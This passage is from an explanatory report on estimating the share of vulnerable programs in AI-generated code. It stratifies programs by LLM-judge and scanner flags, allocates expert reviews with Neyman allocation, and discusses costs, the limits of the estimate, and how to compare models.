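| Group | Working programs | Reviewed | Found vulnerable | Estimated vulnerable in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 2,400 | 150 | 120 (80%) | 1,920 |
| Only the scanner flagged | 1,600 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 320 |
| Neither flagged | 4,000 | 200 | 18 (9%) | 360 |
| Total | 8,000 | 450 | 158 | 2,600 |

The team would estimate that 32.5% of the working programs are vulnerable, with a 95% interval from about 29% to 36%. The secure-and-functional rate would be 54% (5,400 of 10,000). If the team counted every flagged program as vulnerable, its estimate would rise to 50% of working programs. If it reviewed only the flagged programs, its estimate would fall to 28% because it would miss the 360 vulnerable programs in the last group.

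The sample sizes roughly follow Neyman allocation, a standard rule that assigns more reviews to groups that are large or whose programs vary more. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library that includes this rule. Here the estimate is as precise as one from a simple random sample of about 840 programs, which would cost about $15,000 more to review.

Most of that gain depends on having an accurate judge. With Semgrep alone, at the error rates in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, sorting the programs first would help only as much as doing about 5% more reviews. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), which addresses a similar choice, recommends relying on a cheap rater only if its mean squared error is low enough compared with the variance of the expert labels. For yes-or-no verdicts, that error is the share of programs on which the rater and the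 experts disagree. Semgrep's error is 0.37 and the variance of the labels is 0.24, so Semgrep would not qualify as a substitute for expert labels.

The interval covers only the chance involved in choosing the 450 programs, not flaws that the experts and the exploit agent all missed. If the experts overlook one vulnerable program in five and raise no false alarms, the true rate is about 41%. Experts with a different threshold could reach a very different figure, as the two engineers in Lunghi and colleagues' study did.

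The estimate applies to one model and one set of requests. To compare two models, the team would need to review a sample from each. With 450 reviews per model, a difference of less than about 4.5 points could easily be due to chance. The estimate also doesn't show that any particular program is secure, since even a program that neither the judge nor the scanner flagged has about a 9% chance of being vulnerable.

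If the 10,000 programs were instead 50 answers to each of 200 tasks, the team should spread its reviews over as many tasks as possible, because answers to the same task often share flaws. It could also move some of the money from reviews to writing exploit tests, since each test could then be run on 50 programs.
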